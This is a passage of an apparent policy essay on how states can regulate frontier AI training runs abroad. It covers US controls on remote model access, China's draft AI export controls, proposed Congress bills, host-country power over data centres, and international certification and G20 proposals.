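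It is unclear whether the letter was lawful. The department relied partly on a rule about military intelligence agencies in countries such as China and Russia, yet it restricted every foreigner in every country. Mayer Brown adds that the department had told companies in 2009, 2011 and 2014 that using software remotely was not an export. It also notes that Congress was considering a bill to give the department power over remote access. An Anthropic customer with employees in Canada sued, but the department lifted the controls before any court ruled. According to S&P Global (2026), Jeffrey Kessler, who runs the department's export control bureau, later told a House committee that other agencies had not reviewed the order and did not need to.

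Earlier that month, the government had set up a voluntary system for reviewing new models. Just Security notes that it could not have made the system compulsory without statutory authority. The Center for American Progress' *The Trump Administration Has Created a De Facto Licensing System* (2026) argues that the system is voluntary in name only, and Lawfare's *The Many Open Questions About the Trump Administration's New De Facto AI Model Licensing System* (2026) takes a similar view. A developer has a strong reason to volunteer after seeing a rival's models become unavailable overnight.

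This both helps and hurts C. A single letter from Washington restricted a model more than C could have with a statute. But hospitals and software companies in C also lost access to the model, nobody had consulted C, and C had no way to find out what standard Anthropic had failed to meet.

### China's draft controls

On 16 October 2026, China proposed export controls on 23 AI technologies, including some involving models, agents and computing clusters, as AsiaOne reported in *Beijing seeks tighter grip on AI exports amid US rivalry* (2026). The draft covers deploying restricted models overseas but not foreigners' use of a model through a website, app or programming interface, the kind of access that Washington treated as an export in June. It exempts technology already public through open-source releases or papers and would simplify licensing for other open-source exports. Until the final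 list takes effect, companies must register exports of the listed technologies in advance, according to ChinaTalk's *MOFCOM's New Rules and the Future of Chinese AI* (2026).

The controls could matter for a Chinese developer that rents computers in Malaysia, which has to send its training code there and perhaps an earlier model to build on. If the final list covers these, Beijing will be able to decide whether the run takes place. China's commerce ministry named preventing misuse as one of its aims, so it could plausibly require safety tests before granting a licence. But it would be judging what is safe for China, which might not be safe for C.

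China has also tried to keep control over companies that leave. In January 2026 the ministry said it would examine Meta's purchase of Manus, a developer of AI agents whose Chinese founders had moved it to Singapore.

### Three bills in Congress

The June letter rested on powers Congress had granted for other purposes. *The strongest AI bills yet* (Hashim, Irwin and Ford, 2026) describes three bills that would create a frontier AI regulator in the Commerce Department and let the government block dangerous models. None had become law by early December. The bills would do much more to regulate American companies' training abroad than to regulate foreign companies' models.

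The July version of the U.S. House of Representatives' *FRONTIER Act* (2026) covers any entity "operating in interstate or foreign commerce" that has trained, or begun to train, a model with more than 10^26 operations. Its definition of a frontier developer does not depend on where the developer is based or where its computers are. An American company that trains in Abu Dhabi would therefore qualify, and so would a Chinese company that sells access to a large enough model in the United States.

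The heavier duties, such as following a published safety framework and undergoing a yearly audit, apply only to developers that have spent at least $1 billion on AI development in three years. The bill counts only spending "in interstate or foreign commerce". An American developer's payments to a data centre in Abu Dhabi would count, but a Chinese developer's payments to one in Inner Mongolia probably would not, because in American law foreign commerce means trade between the United States and other countries. The Chinese company could therefore sell its model to Americans and still argue that its spending fell below the $1 billion threshold.

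A federal AI safety statute would probably reach an American developer that trains its models abroad, because the developer would write and carry out its safety framework mostly at its American headquarters. The developer might still argue that the statute does not apply, citing *Morrison*, in which the Supreme Court held that a general reference to foreign commerce does not make a statute apply abroad. Congress could remove the doubt by adding one sentence that extends the statute to training abroad.

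The July bill would also give the Commerce Secretary direct power over training runs. According to the Office of Rep. Trahan's *Section-by-Section Summary* (2026), the Secretary could suspend a model's development, deployment or internal use after finding in writing that the model posed an imminent catastrophic risk. A final order would last 90 days, and the Secretary could renew it on a fresh finding. Disobeying it could bring a penalty of up to $10 million per violation per day. The Secretary could thus stop an American company's run in Abu Dhabi by ordering its executives to stop it, without asking the Emirates. The bill went to House committees on 23 July, according to LegiScan's *US HB9925* (2026), and Representative Lori Trahan has since put forward a revised version.

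Senator Adam Schiff's MONITOR Act would require developers to get approval before releasing an advanced model. This suits foreign models better than regulating training does, because Congress can regulate a release in the United States as a domestic event. The Act would do less about a model that a developer trains abroad and never releases.

The SAFE AI Act, which exists only as an outline and a discussion draft, would put government evaluators inside AI companies to test models before the companies use them internally or release them. Hashim and colleagues report that it would also let officials limit how fast a developer's models gain abilities, or how much it puts into developing them. Such a limit would be pointless if an American company could escape it by moving its training run to the Gulf. *Jacobs, Maloy, Beyer Release Outline For Sweeping, Bipartisan AI Safety Legislation* (Office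 of Rep. Sara Jacobs, 2026) does not mention training abroad or foreign developers, but the sponsors are still asking for comments on the text. American evaluators could study the run from the developer's headquarters, but they would need the Emirates' permission to enter a data centre there, and China would certainly not let them into a laboratory in Beijing.

Open-weight models from China are a gap in any such scheme. According to Biometric Update, the older bill, the Artificial Intelligence Risk Evaluation Act, would forbid developers who don't comply with it from releasing models in interstate or foreign commerce, even for free. But a developer with no presence in the United States could ignore it. The administration left open models out of its voluntary framework. "This was never going to be the right tool for Kimi K3 or Qwen," the lobbyist Joseph Hoefer said in Axios' *What Trump's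 AI framework means for China* (2026). When the developer is Chinese, the United States is in C's position, though it has a far larger market and controls the best chips.

### Protecting developers from other countries' rules

A home state can also protect its companies from foreign regulators. The United States has taken its harshest measures against Brazil, but it has also put pressure on Canada and Europe. In February 2025 President Trump told officials to consider tariffs on countries whose taxes, fines or rules target American technology companies. That June he broke off trade talks with Canada over its tax on digital services, and Canada dropped the tax two days later. In December the State Department banned Thierry Breton, a former European commissioner who had championed the EU's rules for online platforms, and four campaigners against online hate and disinformation from entering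 the United States.

The developer's own government can also pass shield laws to limit foreign enforcement. The SPEECH Act of 2010 forbids American courts to enforce foreign libel judgments that fall short of American protections for free speech. Preston Byrne, 4chan's lawyer, has promoted a broader law called the GRANITE Act, which would let Americans sue foreign governments that try to censor them. Wyoming legislators took up a version in 2026, but a US state cannot remove a foreign government's immunity in American courts because a federal statute governs it. The proposal would therefore not have much effect unless Congress acted.

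The American case for these measures is partly about money. Most of the companies large enough to fall under the EU's digital rules are American, and critics in Washington regard the fines as a disguised tariff. Their better argument is that if a company changes its product worldwide to comply with an EU rule, Americans have to live with a rule made by people they cannot vote out.

European officials reply that the EU has a sovereign right to regulate business in its territory, that its rules bind European companies too, and that no company has to sell there. They could add that American law applies to Taiwanese chip factories that use American technology. The EU also has its own shield law, a 1996 regulation that forbids European companies from obeying certain American sanctions, including those on trade with Cuba.

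The democratic objection has some force against foreign rules that change how a developer trains a model, since Americans will use the same model. But it is weak against a duty to test a model or guard its weights. Americans lose nothing when a developer runs another test for pathogens, and in June their own government was worried enough about two models to withdraw them.

Washington would have a stronger reason to stop developers from handing over the results. A report on how to make a model find unknown software flaws is dangerous in itself, and C's regulator may not be able to keep it safe. While the June letter was in force, Anthropic would apparently have needed an American licence just to let the EU's AI Office test Fable 5. A home state could also use the same rule to shield its developers, citing national security as the reason.

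These threats have had mixed results. Canada gave way, but the EU fined X €120 million in December 2025 and began enforcing its rules on frontier models on schedule in August 2026. The EU postponed some other parts of the AI Act, but many European companies had also wanted that.

### The host's hand on the switch

Of the three, only State B can send an inspector into the data centre without asking another government. It can also read the electricity meter, question the technicians, seize the chips and cut the power.

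In the spring of 2021, China cracked down on Bitcoin miners, who run warehouses full of specialised computers. Cambridge University estimates that China's share of the world's mining fell from more than 40 percent to almost nothing by July. Many miners moved to the United States and Kazakhstan, and by the autumn covert operations had brought China's share back to about a fifth. Kazakhstan then cut off its own miners when its grid ran short of power in early 2022. Host states can evidently shut computing down, but they cannot stop it from restarting elsewhere. A developer whose host cut the power could likewise finish training its model in another country, if it could find enough chips there.

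Most hosts have little reason to use this power. A country of 10 million people has about one in 800 of the world's population, so it would suffer roughly that share of the harm from a worldwide pandemic, but it receives all of the data centre's local taxes and rent. If it requires tests that a neighbouring country doesn't, the developer can build its next data centre there instead.

Some countries are already competing for AI developers through the legal terms they offer. In April 2025 Saudi Arabia published a draft law that would let certain data centres on its soil operate under another country's law. That could attract developers who want to keep Saudi officials away from their models. It could also help with safety if the foreign law included a duty to test.

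Shipping faced a similar problem decades ago. Shipowners register their vessels in countries such as Liberia and Panama, which compete for the fees, and for decades some of these countries did little to check that the ships were safe. In 1982 a group of European states agreed to inspect foreign ships in their own ports and detain dangerous ones. A market-access condition for AI works on the same principle, though skipped safety tests are harder to detect than physical defects in a ship.

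Hosts have some reasons to be careful. The US government approved sales of advanced chips to G42 and a Saudi company in November 2025 on condition that they met security and reporting requirements, and a host that let someone steal an American model could lose its supply of chips. But developers also have a security reason to keep the host out, because officials with access to the machines might copy the weights themselves. An agreement that let B's inspectors see test records and power use while the weights stayed encrypted would give them most of what a safety check requires.

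### Borrowing these powers

C can try to persuade A and B to use their authority on its behalf. In *International Governance of Civilian AI* (2023), Trager and colleagues propose an international organisation that would certify countries that adopt and enforce agreed safety standards. Members would ban imports of products that used AI from uncertified countries, and could refuse to sell those countries chips. Aviation has a comparable arrangement. When American officials find that a country supervises its airlines badly, those airlines may not add flights to the United States.

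Under this scheme C would not need any authority over the company. B would send its own inspectors into the data centre, because it would lose trade if it were lax. That would change the host's incentives more than anything C could do alone. But the scheme would work only if the members had enough of the world's market or chip supply for exclusion to hurt. If the United States stayed out, the members would have to ban products built on American models, which hardly any of them could afford to do. The organisation would also need auditors who could tell a regulator that enforces its rules from one that only has them on paper. The proposal also excludes military AI, so a government could keep its most dangerous training runs away from the auditors.

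Caputo and colleagues' paper on a British bill recommends a looser arrangement, in which Britain would rely on credible assurances from foreign regulators and evaluators where it could and keep a power to act directly in emergencies. They also suggest offering free evaluations to developers of open-weight models, who might otherwise have no reason to deal with a British regulator.

American and European drug regulators already accept each other's inspections of medicine factories, so they don't both have to visit the same plant. They first agreed to do this in 1998, but the arrangement wasn't fully working until 2019, because each side had to satisfy itself that the other's inspectors were good enough. In AI, the British and American safety institutes tested an Anthropic model together in 2024, with the company's cooperation.

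Britain has the testers for such a system but lacks a foreign regulator whose assurances it could rely on, since no American agency yet has a statutory duty to check frontier models. The MONITOR or SAFE AI bills could create one, so Britain may depend more on a vote in Congress than on the wording of its own bill. Britain would also need American permission to receive sensitive results. The emergency power would work against companies with staff or customers in Britain, but Britain would face the same difficulties as C with other companies.

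On 30 November 2026, Prime Minister Andy Burnham's office announced that Britain would use its presidency of the G20 group of the largest economies to seek a wider agreement, the "Manchester Compact", in 2027. The compact would cover human oversight, disclosure of risks and incidents, independent checks and beneficial use. Burnham has indicated that international principles should come before a British AI bill, according to Business Quarter's *Britain prioritises international agreement on AI regulation* (2026).

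Uuk reports that the EU is also pressing for a global pact through the G7, the G20 and the United Nations, and hopes that the Democrats' victory in the American midterm elections has made one more likely. Canada has proposed an international Technology Stability Board for AI. The open letter about attacks on European computer systems supports this proposal and calls on the EU to develop its own means of checking developers' claims about their computing and test results.

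The compact's great advantage is that the G20 includes both of the main home states, the United States and China. But the G20 works by consensus and cannot make law, so the compact would bind a developer only where a member wrote it into its own statutes. Saudi Arabia is a member, but the United Arab Emirates, Malaysia and Singapore are not, so developers could train in those three countries unless the compact also obliged home states to regulate their companies' training runs abroad. Britain could also ask home states to promise not to stop their developers from reporting incidents to the countries where the harm occurred, which would require little of them.
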